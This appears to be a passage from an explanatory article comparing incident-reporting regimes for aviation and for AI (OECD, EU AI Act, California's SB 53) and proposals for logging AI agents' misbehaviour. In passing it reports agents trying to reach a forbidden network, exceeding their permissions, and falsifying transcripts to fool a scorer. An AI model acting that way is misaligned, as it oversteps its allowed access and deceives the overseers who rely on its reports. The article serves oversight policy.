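NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can use it to report near misses and any other unsafe situation. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, though this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. These safeguards give people a reason to disclose mistakes that nobody else may have noticed.

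Rules for AI are mostly based on harm. In 2024 the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, published definitions that distinguish AI incidents, in which a system has led to harm, from AI hazards, in which a system could plausibly lead to harm. Near misses count as hazards. But the definitions are meant for governments and don't require companies to report anything.

The European Union's AI Act requires the reporting of serious incidents, defined as those that led to death or serious damage to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An attempt that fails or that a check blocks does not meet this definition.

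California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. Three of the four categories of incident require harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it.

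| | Harm needed? | Duty to report? | Would it cover the failed attempt of 8 May? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation system | No | No | Yes, if AI had an equivalent |
| OECD hazard | No | No | Yes, if it could plausibly have led to harm |
| EU serious incident | Yes | Yes | No |
| California's SB 53 | In three of four categories | Yes | Probably not |

California's fourth category is the only one of these mandatory rules that could capture an AI near miss, and it is narrow. It wouldn't cover an agent that openly tries to reach a forbidden network, because the agent hasn't deceived anyone. It is unclear whether even the falsified transcripts of July would qualify. The agents were trying to fool what they thought was an automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff, and they were taking a test, though the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception.

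Wider reporting would probably have to start with companies' own records. Anthropic keeps an internal log of misbehaviour by agents, including attempts as well as completed actions. The Decoder reports that METR wants all AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers. With a shared log, companies could see which kinds of failure recur at different companies. The staff on call in June would also have had something to compare their alert with.

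Companies have reason to resist publishing candid incident reports, which can attract lawsuits and bad publicity. METR acknowledges that when it drafted its report on the break-in, it considered that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, though it stands by its conclusions. Aviation encourages reporting by offering confidentiality and limited protection from penalties. This is harder to copy for AI because an engineer at an AI company may be disclosing the employer's mistake, whereas a pilot who files a report is disclosing a personal one. Protecting the company could also shield it from responsibility for a fault it had known about for months.

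NASA warns that the number of voluntary reports it receives doesn't show how often something happens, because nobody knows what share of events people report. Counts of interruptions and blocked actions have the same limit. If reports of agents exceeding their permissions doubled in a year, the agents might have become worse, there might be twice as many of them, or more engineers might have decided to file reports. To distinguish these explanations, companies would have to publish how many actions their agents took and how often planted violations went unnoticed.
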